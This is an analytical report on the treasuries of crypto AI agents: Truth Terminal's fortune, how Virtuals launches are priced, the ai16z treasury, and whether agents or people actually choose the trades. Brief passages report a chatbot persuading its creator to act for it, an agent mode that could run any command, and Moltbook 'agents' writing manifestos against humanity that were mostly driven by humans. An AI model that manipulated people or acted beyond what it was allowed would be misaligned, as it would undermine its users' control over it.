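Ayrey announced the promised legal entity, a foundation, at about the same time. *Truth Terminal Foundation Brings Independent AI to Crypto* (Pandey, 2025) reports that a review had found him legally responsible for the wallet, the intellectual property and the chatbot's management. Vasileva adds that lawyers were looking for a way to assign the assets to Truth Terminal without leaving Ayrey with a huge tax bill on their paper value. The foundation can hire staff, give grants and buy computer chips. Ayrey called it a short-term solution and planned a council to run it, and he eventually aimed to make the chatbot a "sovereign, independent entity".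 Dodge describes the foundation as a structure that lets the AI enter into contracts with the help of human custodians, which in practice means that the custodians sign them.

MDZ identifies the foundation as a non-profit called Truth Collective, which still managed the assets when MDZ published its article. Orb, a Solana transaction viewer, labels one address as the group's multi-signature wallet on a page titled *TruthTerminal Truth Collective Multisig Transaction History*. The label could be wrong, but it fits the plan for a council. If it is right, Truth Terminal's money has moved from a wallet that one person managed to one that several people must agree to use, and the model has had no key to either.

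The law probably doesn't prevent the chatbot from spending its fortune, because a wallet needs no legal status and the foundation could connect the model to a small one at any time. MDZ argues that the chatbot can't spend the money because no legal system has a way to deal with it. Ayrey did need a foundation for legal reasons, since somebody has to be responsible for the assets and pay tax on them.

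### What each figure covers

The published estimates of Truth Terminal's wealth range from thousands of dollars to tens of millions, largely because they count different things.

| Date | Figure | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | About $50,000 | Ettinger | Andreessen's bitcoin, most of which soon moved to other wallets |
| 15 October 2024 | About $656,000 | Arkham | The first Solana wallet: 1.93 million GOAT and some other memecoins |
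| 20 October 2024 | About $1 million | Lazar | The 1.93 million GOAT alone, at 52 cents each |
| Late October 2024 | $4.4 million | Blockworks | The SCOOP in the Solana wallet |
| January 2025 | $43 million | Vasileva | A newer treasury with over 500 kinds of token, mostly gifts |
| Peak, no date given | $66 million | MDZ | Truth Terminal's tokens, with no wallet named |
| 30 November 2025 | $17,485 | Yu and colleagues | "Current" assets under management, with no wallet named |

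Truth Terminal could probably have turned a larger share of its $1 million of October 2024 into cash than of its $43 million of January 2025. By 25 October GOAT had a large market, and Lazar thought the chatbot could probably have sold its small share for a good part of the quoted value. Vasileva writes that the $43 million couldn't readily be turned into cash without killing the projects whose coins made it up. Over $25 million of it was a single gift of a token called BORI. She gives the remaining Fartcoin as 5.1 billion coins worth $7.41 million, but at $1.45 each that must be 5.1 million coins.

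MDZ's figure of $66 million can't be for GOAT alone, although the article mentions it alongside GOAT's peak. MDZ values the total GOAT supply at $1 billion, so Truth Terminal would have needed to hold 6.6 per cent of it, more than ten times the share Vasileva reports. The figure may include hundreds of other donated coins, in which case the same doubts apply to it.

In October 2024, a viral story claimed that a chatbot had "spawned" 150 million dollars, a figure that was actually GOAT's market capitalisation. In the best-known sceptical reply, an X user called vulturecorso wrote that the wallet held 300,000 dollars "because people send it memecoins for free", and that none of it was trading profit from Andreessen's grant. This was correct. The user also claimed that the AI "didn't plan or manipulate anyone", which is harder to settle. In a conversation on Infinite Backrooms, Truth Terminal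 had listed a token launch to raise 5 million dollars among its goals, and it posted the name Goatseus Maximus before anyone linked the coin to it. But a model trained on a goatse religion could easily produce such text without any plan, and Ayrey helped choose what came out. The record does support the claim that people gave money because of what the chatbot wrote. Ayrey said it had persuaded him, too, to act on its behalf.

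The label "AI millionaire" accurately described one wallet's paper value in late October 2024. It was wrong about ownership, since the law treated Ayrey as responsible for the assets, and misleading about control.

Unless the foundation had spent or given away nearly everything, the 17,485 dollars covers only part of what remained of the 43 million dollar fortune. The agent tokens that Yu and colleagues tracked fell by between 88 and 99 per cent from their peaks, and GOAT peaked at a market capitalisation of about 1.3 billion dollars, or roughly 1.30 dollars a coin. Even after a 99 per cent fall, the 1.93 million GOAT from the first wallet would have been worth about 25,000 dollars, and the foundation had more GOAT than that, as well as whatever remained from the Fartcoin sale. The original wallet had moved its Fartcoin to a new address in January, so the figure may describe a mostly emptied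 address.

Yu and colleagues' paper doesn't settle which address it was. Their survey lists Truth Terminal among projects with no blockchain address against which to check trades, but their performance analysis includes it among treasuries with publicly known addresses. That analysis finds a loss for Truth Terminal's treasury, even though the treasury was made up of gifts, because the method can't tell a gift from a trade and treats every increase in a wallet's balance as a purchase at that day's price. If a stranger sends coins worth $100 and they fall to $10, the treasury shows a $90 loss, even though it received them for free.

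## How do launchpads give an agent a treasury, and how much have treasuries held?

Truth Terminal's treasury grew haphazardly, as strangers sent it coins in the hope of a mention. Launchpads made linking an agent to a token a standard product. A developer pays a fee, and the launchpad creates a token for the agent and starts selling it. Virtuals Protocol introduced this kind of sale in October 2024, and Yu and colleagues count more than 17,000 agents launched there by September 2025. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a paper on trust between AI agents and blockchains, compared 13 agent projects that had listed tokens and found that Virtuals accounted for about 90 per cent of their combined market capitalisation.

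A launch gives the agent a token and a wallet, but very little of the buyers' money ends up in that wallet.

### How Virtuals sells an agent's token

Virtuals sells an agent's token on a bonding curve, a formula that raises the price as people buy and lowers it as they sell. Buyers pay in VIRTUAL, the launchpad's own token. According to *Virtuals*, a launch guide from one of the platform's agent projects, the creator pays a fee of 100 VIRTUAL, worth about 150 dollars when the guide came out, and can buy the agent's tokens before anyone else.

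The curve follows the same rule as the trading pools described earlier: the number of tokens multiplied by the amount of money stays the same. But a new curve has no money in it, so under that rule the price would start at zero. Metaplex's *Launch Types*, which documents a similar sales tool on Solana, explains the usual solution. The formula adds a "virtual reserve", an amount of money that isn't there, to the real money. (The term has nothing to do with the name Virtuals.)

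The guide gives only a few sample results, but they match a supply of 1 billion tokens and a virtual reserve of 6,000 VIRTUAL. If V is the amount of VIRTUAL that buyers have paid in, after a 1 per cent fee, the rule is

(6,000 + V) × tokens left = 6,000 × 1 billion

and the price of the next token, in VIRTUAL, is the money divided by the tokens left:

price = (6,000 + V) ÷ tokens left = (6,000 + V)² ÷ (6,000 × 1 billion)

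*Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (2026) derives the same formula for Pump.fun, a memecoin launchpad on Solana, using symbols instead of numbers.

Suppose Leila launches an agent and immediately spends 2,000 VIRTUAL on its token. After the fee, V is 1,980, so she gets 248 million tokens, or 24.8 per cent of the supply, and 752 million are left. The price rises from 0.000006 VIRTUAL to about 0.0000106, which puts the market capitalisation at about 10,600 VIRTUAL. If other buyers then bring the total spent to 42,000 VIRTUAL, 126 million tokens are left and the price is about 63 times its starting price.

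The size of the virtual reserve seems to be adjustable. Code4rena's *Virtuals Protocol* (2025) reports on an audit in which independent researchers competed to find flaws in the platform's code. In one of their tests, the first 100 VIRTUAL bought 32.3 million tokens, which fits the same formula with a reserve of 3,000.

The sale on the curve ends at 42,000 VIRTUAL, and the token "graduates" to a pool on Uniswap, a widely used exchange on Ethereum and related networks, where anyone can trade it against VIRTUAL. According to *Graduation*, from the documentation of VaderAI, a trading agent launched on the platform, the agent also gets access to Virtuals' GAME software and a listing on the main website. The creator can pay the full 42,000 in the first transaction, which many traders take as a sign of commitment.

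The threshold is a fixed amount of VIRTUAL, so its dollar value varies widely. The guide and VaderAI both give a figure of about $63,000. It was worth about $213,000 at VIRTUAL's record price of $5.07, reached in January 2025 according to DefiLlama, a site that tracks the finances of blockchain projects. By early October 2026, when the price was 44 cents, that had fallen to about $18,500.

When an agent's token graduates, its market capitalisation is about 377,000 VIRTUAL, but buyers have paid in only 42,000, most of them at prices far below the latest one. Even when reported accurately, the market capitalisation of a new agent's token is therefore about nine times what people have spent on it.

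### How much of the money reaches the agent

Almost none of the 42,000 VIRTUAL goes to the agent. In the code that Code4rena reviewed, the software creates the final token, a trading pool, a voting body for token holders, the agent's NFT and a wallet attached to it. It puts the buyers' VIRTUAL and the unsold tokens into the pool, and no step deposits anything in the wallet. Virtuals then locks the pool for ten years, according to Datawallet's *What is Virtuals Protocol?*. The lock stops the creator from withdrawing the pool's money and disappearing, but it also stops the agent from spending it.

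The code also sends the new NFT, which controls the wallet, to an address labelled "vault" and records the founder separately. The founder therefore doesn't automatically control the agent's wallet, because whoever holds the vault's key controls it unless the NFT is transferred to another address.

A creator can still fund the agent with tokens they bought early. Suppose Leila gives her 248 million tokens to her agent, and the agent sells them all right after graduation. The pool holds about 126 million tokens and 41,580 VIRTUAL, so the agent receives roughly 27,600 VIRTUAL before fees. At $1.50 per VIRTUAL, that is about $41,000 from tokens that cost Leila $3,000. Nearly all of this comes from the people who bought after her, whose tokens are now worth very little.

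Someone can also push a token through graduation without any real demand. In another of the audit's tests, a trader with borrowed money spent 35,000 VIRTUAL on the curve, enough for graduation under the test's settings, and received 89 per cent of all the tokens. The trader then sold them into the new pool for about 32,200 VIRTUAL, losing only about 2,800 and leaving about 2,900 in the pool. Graduation alone is therefore not evidence that much money remains to buy the token.

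Trading also brings in income, because Virtuals takes a 1 per cent tax on trades. Accounts differ on who gets it while the token is still on the curve. Forkast, a crypto news site, reports that the creator receives 70 per cent and the platform 30 per cent. TokenRadar's *Virtuals Protocol (VIRTUAL)* reports that the platform keeps everything until graduation and creators get 70 per cent only afterwards. The code in the audit fits TokenRadar's account better, because it sends the tax from the curve to a single address called "treasury", apparently the platform's own. After graduation, the token's code collects the tax and sends it to a "project tax recipient", an address that an administrator can change. The agent receives this money only if that address is its own wallet.

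Creators' earnings from the tax on agent tokens are large compared with what agents have held. DefiLlama's quarterly figures for the tax add up to about 45 million dollars from the last quarter of 2024 to the start of October 2026. If creators received 70 per cent of it throughout, they earned around 32 million. According to TokenRadar, the platform automatically converts their share into SOL or cbBTC, a token backed by bitcoin, so they would have had little trouble spending it. An agent's creator may well have made more spendable money from its token than the agent ever held.

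This income has shrunk since the boom. The tax on agent tokens brought in 11.48 million dollars in the first quarter of 2025 and 3.54 million in the third quarter of 2026. Combined income from curve taxes and launch fees fell much further, from 20.92 million dollars in the last quarter of 2024 to 2,810 dollars in the third quarter of 2026. Part of that fall reflects a change of method. In April 2025, according to the crypto investment firm DWF Labs, Virtuals replaced the curve with a format called Genesis, which allocated tokens according to how active buyers had been on the platform. But curve taxes and launch fees had already dropped by more than 60 per cent in the first quarter of 2025.

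Usage fees go to the agent more directly. Forkast reports that users pay in VIRTUAL each time they use an agent's model, and the payment goes into that agent's own wallet. An agent that people want to use could build up a treasury this way, even if its token were worthless.

Virtuals has kept changing how launches fund development. A January 2026 article on the site of the crypto exchange MEXC describes a format called Pegasus, which again uses a bonding curve and sets aside no tokens for the developer, who must buy them on the same terms as everyone else. Another format, Unicorn, was a response to developers' complaints that they had no way to raise capital. Coin Bureau, a crypto education site, reported in October 2026 that standard launches still use curves priced in VIRTUAL, while a newer kind prices an agent's token in tokenised company shares. It also reported that an agent can do paid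 work through the platform without having a token.

### The ai16z treasury

The ai16z project tried to use its token to fund an agent's trading directly. It started in October 2024 as a DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation), a group whose members hold tokens and vote on how to use shared funds. Its flagship was a trading agent, whose code became the ElizaOS framework. The project's name was a play on a16z, short for the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, and in January 2025 the project renamed itself ElizaOS to avoid confusion with the firm.

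The team told Yu and colleagues that its original goal was "aggregating alpha", or collecting information that other traders don't yet have. The agent would combine social media talk, blockchain data and private tips to buy small memecoins before the wider market noticed them. The plan made some sense because few professional traders research such small coins, but it also steered the treasury towards assets that are hard to sell.

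The treasury's money came through the ai16z token. Yu and colleagues don't give the amount raised in the first sale, and nobody can tell from the balance alone where the holdings came from, because a treasury can grow in several ways. A project can sell its token for SOL and buy other coins with the proceeds, keep some of its own tokens, or receive tokens from outsiders, as Truth Terminal did.

The ai16z token's market capitalisation peaked at 2.72 billion dollars on 9 January 2025. The treasury's highest value was 22.96 million dollars, less than 1% of that. Even this comparison overstates the assets behind the token, because the ai16z token was itself one of the treasury's three largest holdings. The treasury therefore gained value when the token's price rose, even without new money, and lost value when it fell.

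On 30 November 2025 the project had 138,957 dollars under management, 0.6 per cent of the peak. Falling prices can't easily explain the whole drop. If every holding had lost 99 per cent of its value, matching the worst fall among the agent tokens in the study, about 230,000 dollars would have remained. Some of the treasury's coins may have fallen further than that, the project may have spent money or moved coins to another address, or the two figures may cover different wallets. The study also found that the treasury's trading was strongly profitable, which suggests that assets left the wallet, since it would not be nearly empty if it had kept those gains.

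### Ten treasuries and their tokens

Yu and Sui work at Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, and Zhao works at Ava Labs, the company behind the Avalanche blockchain. Both companies would benefit from a healthy market for agents, so there is little reason to suspect that the authors exaggerated its problems.

The study covered October 2024 to November 2025 and started with about 1,900 projects that CoinGecko had tagged as AI, plus 182 venture-funded companies from a second database. It kept the 1,035 that worked with decentralised finance (DeFi), meaning trading and lending run by blockchain programs without a bank or broker, and that existed mainly to invest and claimed to use AI. It describes 10 of these in detail, chosen as well-known examples of each type of strategy, and does not claim that they are typical.

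Five of the ten had no public figure for the money they managed. Of the other five, Giza, a service that looks for the best returns on users' deposits, managed the most, with 6.89 million dollars on 30 November 2025. That money was in its users' own wallets rather than a treasury. Giza reported 30,000 agents, so the average agent had about 230 dollars. The other four, including ai16z and Truth Terminal, managed about 200,000 dollars in total.

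To measure treasuries over time, Yu and colleagues assembled a different group of ten, of which only ai16z and an agent called Axelrod were also in the survey. Each project had published its treasury address and had a token with a trading history and visible trades. Yu and colleagues added up what each address held at the end of every day, at market prices. The table below gives the peak value of each treasury and token, and the last column divides the token's peak by the treasury's.

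| Project | Framework | Largest holdings | Peak treasury | Peak market capitalisation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z | ElizaOS | degenai, fxn, ai16z | $22,963,939 | $2.72 billion | 118 |
| TOPKEK | ElizaOS | SOL, Kolwaii, CRISPR | $1,446,523 | $2.31 million | 1.6 |
| kotopia | ElizaOS | SOL, USDC, koto | $1,065,964 | $1.11 million | 1.0 |
| Big PharmAI | ElizaOS | BIO, SOL, Big PharmAI | $694,838 | $57.9 million | 83 |
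| bAInance Labs | ElizaOS | WSOL, kotopia | $691,561 | $7.81 million | 11 |
| Aiccelerate DAO | ElizaOS | SOL, bAInance, Ropirito | $171,956 | $275 million | 1,600 |
| ICM | ElizaOS | CPT, SPLAT, ICM | $152,874 | $28.4 million | 186 |
| Vader AI | Virtuals | ETH, USDC, VIRTUAL | $27,470 | $143 million | 5,190 |
| Ribbita | Virtuals | ETH, USDC, DEGEN | $25,317 | $428,160 | 17 |
| Axelrod | Virtuals | VIRTUAL, ETH, cbBTC | $2,244 | $22.7 million | 10,110 |

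The peak values of the ten treasuries add up to about 27.2 million dollars. Their combined holdings were always lower than this because they peaked on different days. ai16z accounts for 84 per cent of the total, and the other nine for about 4.3 million. Only three treasuries passed 1 million dollars, and five never reached 200,000.

The total leaves out some agents' treasuries. The study covered only projects with a public wallet address, and it excluded Truth Terminal from this group, whose treasury held 43 million dollars on paper in January 2025, more than all ten peaks combined. There is no comparable count for 2026, only the token count by Shen and colleagues.

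The treasuries of the three agents on Virtuals peaked at a combined 55,000 dollars, even though their tokens were worth up to 166 million. Small treasuries are to be expected when a token sale puts the buyers' money into a pool rather than the agents' treasuries. The three include Vader AI, which had the third most valuable token of the ten agents.

Yu and colleagues write that the ratio of market capitalisation to treasury went above 10,000 for both Vader AI and Axelrod, but their own peak values support this only for Axelrod and give about 5,200 for Vader AI. The ratios in the text may come from particular days when the treasury was smaller, although Yu and colleagues describe them as peak figures. They also write that ai16z's treasury was about 20 times the size of the next largest, while their table gives 16 times. These discrepancies don't change the overall picture, since eight of the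 ten ratios are still above 10.

The paper compares these ratios with those of established DeFi services such as Aave and Uniswap, whose tokens are worth less than the funds in their programs. This is a little unfair to the agents, because most of the funds in Aave belong to customers who can withdraw them. Public companies that exist mainly to hold cryptocurrency are a better comparison, and their shares trade at about one to three times the value of their coins. TOPKEK and kotopia were priced within that range, and most of the others were far outside it.

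A high ratio doesn't prove that a token is overpriced. Buyers of a software company's shares pay for its future profits rather than its cash, and some buyers of ai16z may have been paying for the ElizaOS framework, which many developers used. But a token need not give its holders any claim on profits or on the treasury. Most of the ElizaOS tokens peaked between late December 2024 and mid-January 2025. A wave of enthusiasm for agents is a better explanation for this than so many unrelated projects reaching their best prospects within the same few weeks. Nearly all the treasuries peaked days or weeks after their tokens did, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign that money reached the agents only once speculation was fading.

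Some projects' treasuries also depended on the value of other projects' tokens. bAInance Labs held kotopia's token, and Aiccelerate held bAInance's. If traders lost faith in agents, these tokens would probably fall together, so holding several coins gave the treasuries less protection than it seemed to.

### What a treasury would fetch

All these are paper values, and what an agent could really have spent depends on the pools where it would have to sell.

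Suppose a pool holds 10 million tokens and 100,000 dollars, so that a token costs one cent. An agent has 50 million of these tokens, and its dashboard shows 500,000 dollars. If the agent sells all of them, the pool ends up with 60 million tokens. To keep the product the same, it must hold on to 16,667 dollars, and it pays out the rest:

100,000 × 50 ÷ 60 ≈ 83,000 dollars

The agent receives about 17 per cent of what the dashboard showed, before fees. The first 10 million tokens bring in 50,000 dollars, and the remaining 40 million only 33,000 more. Selling slowly helps only if new buyers arrive in the meantime. A hundred small sales on the same afternoon would bring in the same total.

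In general, an agent that sells everything into one pool receives

pool's tokens ÷ (pool's tokens + agent's tokens)

of the paper value. If the agent holds a tenth as many tokens as the pool, it gets 91 per cent. If it holds the same number, it gets half, and with ten times as many it gets 9 per cent. It can never receive more than the dollars in the pool, whatever the dashboard shows.

This matters most for the ElizaOS treasuries. Yu and colleagues found that, apart from the main currency of their blockchain, agents held mostly coins with a market capitalisation below 10 million dollars. By contrast, the largest holdings of established DAOs such as Uniswap's were all in tokens with a market capitalisation above 50 million. The pools for coins below 10 million are usually small too. An agent that bought a large share of such a coin early, as ai16z planned to do, would have the most trouble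 selling when its holding had risen in value on paper.

More than 300,000 wallets have held ai16z, the project's own token, so there were probably enough buyers to absorb a modest sale by the treasury in January 2025. But anyone could watch the treasury's address. Holders who saw the project selling might have sold too, and the price could have dropped by much more than the pool formula predicts.

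The study lists each treasury's top holdings but not the amounts, so nobody can calculate how much selling the 22.96 million in holdings would have raised. The smaller treasuries whose top holdings were SOL, ether or USDC were probably worth much closer to their stated value. kotopia's treasury peaked at 1.07 million dollars, and most of that may have been spendable because its two largest holdings were SOL and USDC. Almost no one noticed kotopia, because its token was never worth more than 1.1 million.

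## Do the agents make the decisions themselves?

Anyone can look up which coins kotopia's treasury bought, but the records don't show whether a language model or a person picked them. The same is true of every treasury that Yu and colleagues measured. Some agents choose and send their own payments. The software for this is easy to get, but nobody knows how many agents do this, because projects rarely give outsiders a way to check.

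### What ten well-known projects did

Only three of the ten projects that Yu and colleagues examined closely were actively trading pooled money: ai16z, Axelrod, and Alpha Arena, a contest in which language models trade with the organisers' funds. Axal and Giza deposited users' money in services that pay a return. The other five gave advice or simulated trades. One of these, AIXBT, which suggests trades on social media, had 421,080 token holders but managed only $3,393.

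*SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, uses the term "autonomous financial agent" only for software that holds assets, plans and carries out transactions, and does not need human approval for each one. AIXBT does not meet this definition because it only advises, and TrueNorth does not meet it because users approve each trade.

Yu and colleagues chose the projects to illustrate different strategies. Their figure of three in ten covers what each project did with money, not who made the choices, so it is not an estimate of how many agents decide for themselves. For example, Giza's software might move a user's deposit without asking, but Giza is not one of the three. A person might have picked every coin that ai16z bought.

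Yu and colleagues tried to determine whether the agents in ten projects made their own decisions. Four of the projects (AIXBT, Axelrod, ai16z and Alpha Arena) had public addresses, but the researchers still couldn't tell whether software had sent a transaction on its own or a person had signed it. The other six were harder to check, and four of those worked through individual users' wallets, so there was no shared treasury to inspect.

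### What the developers said

Yu and colleagues also interviewed core contributors to ElizaOS and Virtuals. The Virtuals team said that most agents on the platform were basic API integrations. An API lets one program request data or actions from another, so such an agent might fetch a token's price and have the model write a post about it, without ever trading. The team said there were "not a ton" of agents at an advanced level of execution.

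The ElizaOS team said "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight and specialised information. It hoped to build a "trust marketplace", where people would contribute what they know and agents would turn it into trading advice. Both teams thought a trading agent needs help from people with trading expertise.

These admissions are somewhat credible because both teams benefit when the public thinks agents are capable. But the ElizaOS remark also supports the team's plan for a marketplace of human tips. Two interviews are a small sample, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, and neither team provided a count.

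When a person supplies the judgement behind an agent's decision, the decision is partly theirs. Suppose Leila tells her agent to buy any coin that one of three traders she admires has praised. The model reads the traders' posts and buys a coin one of them praised. It chose the coin and the timing, but only from coins praised by traders Leila had picked. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) calls a similar arrangement on a social network "delegated agency": people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and the software acts on them. Leila's purchase still counts as autonomous execution, meaning the agent chose and sent the transaction without a person approving it.

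### Why the ledger doesn't show who chose

A valid signature proves only that someone or something used the wallet's key, so if a creator trades with their own copy of the key, their purchases look just like the agent's.

The usual signs of a bot, such as regular timing and identical amounts, don't help either, because a genuine agent is also a program and may well pay the same tenth of a cent a thousand times. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make this point in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, a study of x402, a protocol through which software pays for data and online services in stablecoins. They instead checked whether the money reached anyone outside the payer's own group of wallets.

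Of 136.7 million x402 payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026, 21.2 per cent went from a wallet to itself or around a closed loop. Another 63.8 per cent passed between wallets that researchers linked through shared funding or suspiciously similar addresses. The payments totalled 44.1 million dollars, of which only 187,861 dollars demonstrably reached a service that the researchers could name. They don't claim that one person controlled each group of wallets, since a company that runs wallets for many customers' agents would look the same. They can use this method to expose faked customers, but not to tell whether a model chose any particular payment.

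### What would show it

The simplest evidence would be a log in which the agent's software records each prompt, the model's reply and the resulting trade, and signs every entry. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) argues that wallet software should keep records of who authorised what and why, because that software turns a model's choice into an authorised payment. But an operator who controls the software can trade by hand and write a false entry. Publishing a fingerprint of each entry on a blockchain before the trade would prevent the operator from editing the entry later, but not from writing a false one in the first place.

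Many developers lack such records even for their own use. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classified 377 problems reported in agent software for blockchains. Sixty-eight concerned missing logs, measurements or error details. One person asked for identifiers linking an agent's request to the signature and transaction that followed.

A TEE attestation is stronger evidence. If a key has never left the sealed processor, and the attested program takes no trading instructions from people, the program must have sent the payment. TEE_HEE's model ran outside the TEE, but a developer could fix that by running the model inside one. Allen and colleagues also point out that the machine's operator can interrupt a TEE, return it to an earlier saved state and feed it different inputs. An operator who disliked a planned trade could therefore block it before it reached the blockchain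 and rerun the agent until it chose one they preferred, much as Ayrey selected branches of Truth Terminal's text. Developers can guard against this by having several machines, or a blockchain, keep track of the latest state, though Allen and colleagues report that the blockchain versions often have flaws.

Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a particular model produced a particular reply to a particular input, without anyone having to trust the hardware. They take a lot of computing, and they don't reveal who wrote the input. If Ana adds "buy HomeworkCoin now" to the prompt and the model buys it, the proof will be valid, but Ana will have made the decision. To tell whether the agent made the decision itself, an outsider would also need to know what went into the prompt, or at least that nobody could slip instructions into it.

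Yu and colleagues recommend that projects adopt methods like these. ERC-8004, a standard for public registries of agents, includes a registry where independent parties can record checks of an agent's work, such as TEE attestations and zero-knowledge proofs. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the standard on Ethereum, Base and BNB Smart Chain in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* and found no working deployment of that registry by 13 May 2026. The standard's identity registry had more than 170,000 entries on the three networks, but only 3 per cent of those on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base had a valid description file and at least one live service.

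### People posing as agents

The best-documented cases come from Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents only that opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, agents seemed to be founding a religion and writing manifestos against humanity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz then discovered that the site had left its database open, and that about 17,000 human accounts were behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. It also reports that the news site 404 Media found that people could use the flaw to post as any agent.

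Li used timing to estimate how often people had intervened. Moltbook's agents typically ran on a framework called OpenClaw, which wakes them at set intervals of four hours or more. For each of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An agent that posts every four hours scores close to 0. An agent that a person prompts three times in an hour and then leaves alone for two days scores well above 1. Li classed the 15.3 per cent of accounts that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8 per cent above 1 as human-influenced, and left the rest undecided. None of the six viral stories that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

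The method is indirect, since an agent on an unreliable computer also posts irregularly, and a person can write posts by hand and schedule them. Li's other indicators, such as promotional wording, showed no relation to the timing. But when a security breach took the site offline for 44 hours and logged every agent out, the irregular accounts came back first, which is consistent with people watching them closely.

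Li reports that a memecoin rose 1,800 per cent on the idea that the agents had become sentient, and that posts promoting cryptocurrency came overwhelmingly from agents with strong signs of human prompting. Both Moltbook studies cover posts rather than payments, but an agent's trades would be easier to fake than its posts, because a person would need only the wallet's key and the operator usually has a copy.

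### What the wallets of 2026 show

Jin and colleagues tried to measure agents' activity on blockchains directly. On 3 August 2026 they counted 386,665 identities registered under ERC-8004 on 26 blockchains. Of these, 20,922 advertised a service through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets agents find and use outside tools. A month later, Shen and colleagues counted more identities on fewer blockchains, so either registrations jumped or the two teams counted differently.

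The researchers sampled such identities on Celo, Base and BNB Smart Chain and traced them to 605 wallets. Between January and the start of August, 445 of the wallets sent 87,359 successful transactions. About 15 per cent of these were trades on decentralised exchanges, and roughly a third were token transfers or approvals. The researchers couldn't identify the purpose of more than half.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a transaction from one of these wallets doesn't prove that an agent initiated it. According to Xiong and colleagues, the registry also lists the owner's address as a newly registered agent's wallet until the owner sets a different one. An unknown share of the 605 could therefore be wallets that people use for their own trading.

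The number of transactions doesn't show whether the agents make the decisions themselves. The active wallets averaged 196 transactions each over seven months, slightly less than one a day. On BNB Smart Chain the average was 67, about one every three days. A person could easily do this by hand, but a cautious agent might trade just as rarely.

Jin and colleagues also counted 11.64 million x402 payments on Base in 30 days, averaging 5.5 cents, and concluded that x402 had established an active payment market. But most of those payments probably went back and forth between linked wallets, unless behaviour changed sharply after June, when Ling and colleagues' data end.

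### Automation without autonomy

In a survey from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), Allen and colleagues argue that people who say a wallet makes an agent autonomous are confusing three things. Intelligence autonomy is a system's ability to act on what it perceives and learns instead of following fixed rules. Execution autonomy is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown, which programs on a blockchain have because no single operator runs them. Automation means that software can trade and pay "without human approval loops".

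They conclude that a wallet provides only automation. (Their "execution autonomy" is different from autonomous execution. An agent on Ana's laptop that buys coins without asking her is capable of autonomous execution, but it has no execution autonomy, because she can close the laptop.)

They are right about what a wallet adds, but automation is all an agent needs to spend money. Suppose Ana gives her agent 500 dollars, sets no limits and goes to bed. Overnight, the agent reads a post praising a cryptocurrency and spends all the money on it. Ana can shut the agent down in the morning, but she can't undo the purchase. Execution autonomy would matter only if she wanted to prevent another purchase. Intelligence autonomy matters more here, because an ordinary trading bot buys only when its rule applies, whereas the model could buy for almost any reason it came across, including a stranger's post.

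*How are AI agents used?* (2026) makes the related point that an agent's autonomy depends on how people configure the system, not on which tools the agent has. Two agents can have the same function for swapping tokens, but one may need a person to approve the swap while the other doesn't. In the problem reports that Jin and colleagues collected, one project had a "yolo" mode that let its agent run any command on the computer. After someone reported this, the project added access controls for individual tools.

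### Do the findings from 2025 still hold?

Yu and colleagues' survey of projects stops in November 2025, and models have improved since. The remark that language models can't trade well without human insight is the most likely to be out of date. According to *How are AI agents used?*, research agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 can make steady progress through long projects. But staying organised for days is a different skill from predicting prices, which is better tested by contests in which models trade unaided.

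The claim that most agents were basic integrations is probably out of date too. With the wallet products of 2026, a user can let an agent pay for things without writing a trading plugin, so more agents probably send their own payments now. Jin and colleagues' study is the closest to an update, but it doesn't establish how many agents do this.

Better models haven't made it easier to tell an agent's payment from a person's, because the difficulty comes from how blockchains record payments. They may make it harder, since someone who trades by hand can now ask a model to write a convincing reason for each trade and publish the results as the agent's log.

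## Have the agents made money, and for whom?

Blockchain records show which wallets ended up with more money, but not who chose each trade. Using these records, Yu and colleagues estimated that the treasuries of 11 agent projects were up $34.3 million in total, while the 925,323 wallets that had held the projects' own tokens were down $191.7 million in total. Both figures depend on how the calculation treats coins that moved between wallets without a sale.

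### How to calculate a trader's profit

Suppose Ana buys 100 HomeworkCoins at 1 dollar each, later buys another 100 at 3 dollars each, and then sells 150 at 2 dollars each. Because the coins are identical, calculating her profit requires a rule for which ones she sold. Yu and colleagues use "first in, first out" (FIFO), which assumes that she sold the oldest coins first. She gains 100 dollars on the 100 coins she bought at 1 dollar and loses 50 dollars on the 50 she bought at 3 dollars. Her realised gain, the profit on coins she has sold, is therefore 50 dollars.

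She still has 50 coins. They cost her 150 dollars and are worth 100 at the latest price, so she has an unrealised loss of 50. Her total profit is zero, because she spent 400 dollars, received 300 and holds coins worth 100. A different rule about which coins she sold first would change the split between realised and unrealised profit, but not the total.

Yu and colleagues used changes in wallet balances rather than individual trades. They counted any increase as a purchase at that day's price, as they did with Truth Terminal's gifts, and any decrease as a sale. They did this for every coin in a treasury, but only for the project's own token in a token holder's wallet. They left out the agents on Virtuals because buyers there pay for every agent's token in VIRTUAL, which makes it hard to link a holding of VIRTUAL to a particular agent. All 11 projects are on Solana. Seven are the ElizaOS projects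 whose treasuries the study measured, and the others are Truth Terminal, Zerebro, Lola and Nuclease DAO.

### What the token holders lost

By the end of February 2026, 28 per cent of the wallets had made money on the tokens, 62 per cent had lost money and the rest had broken even. The typical loss was tiny; the median ai16z holder, for example, was down $3.93.

The top 1 per cent of winning wallets, 2,590 in all, made 1.81 billion dollars, or 81.4 per cent of all gains. They averaged about 700,000 dollars each, and one ai16z wallet made 158.2 million. All the winners together must therefore have made about 2.2 billion dollars, and the losers must have lost about 2.4 billion. These sums nearly cancel, probably because holders mostly traded with each other.

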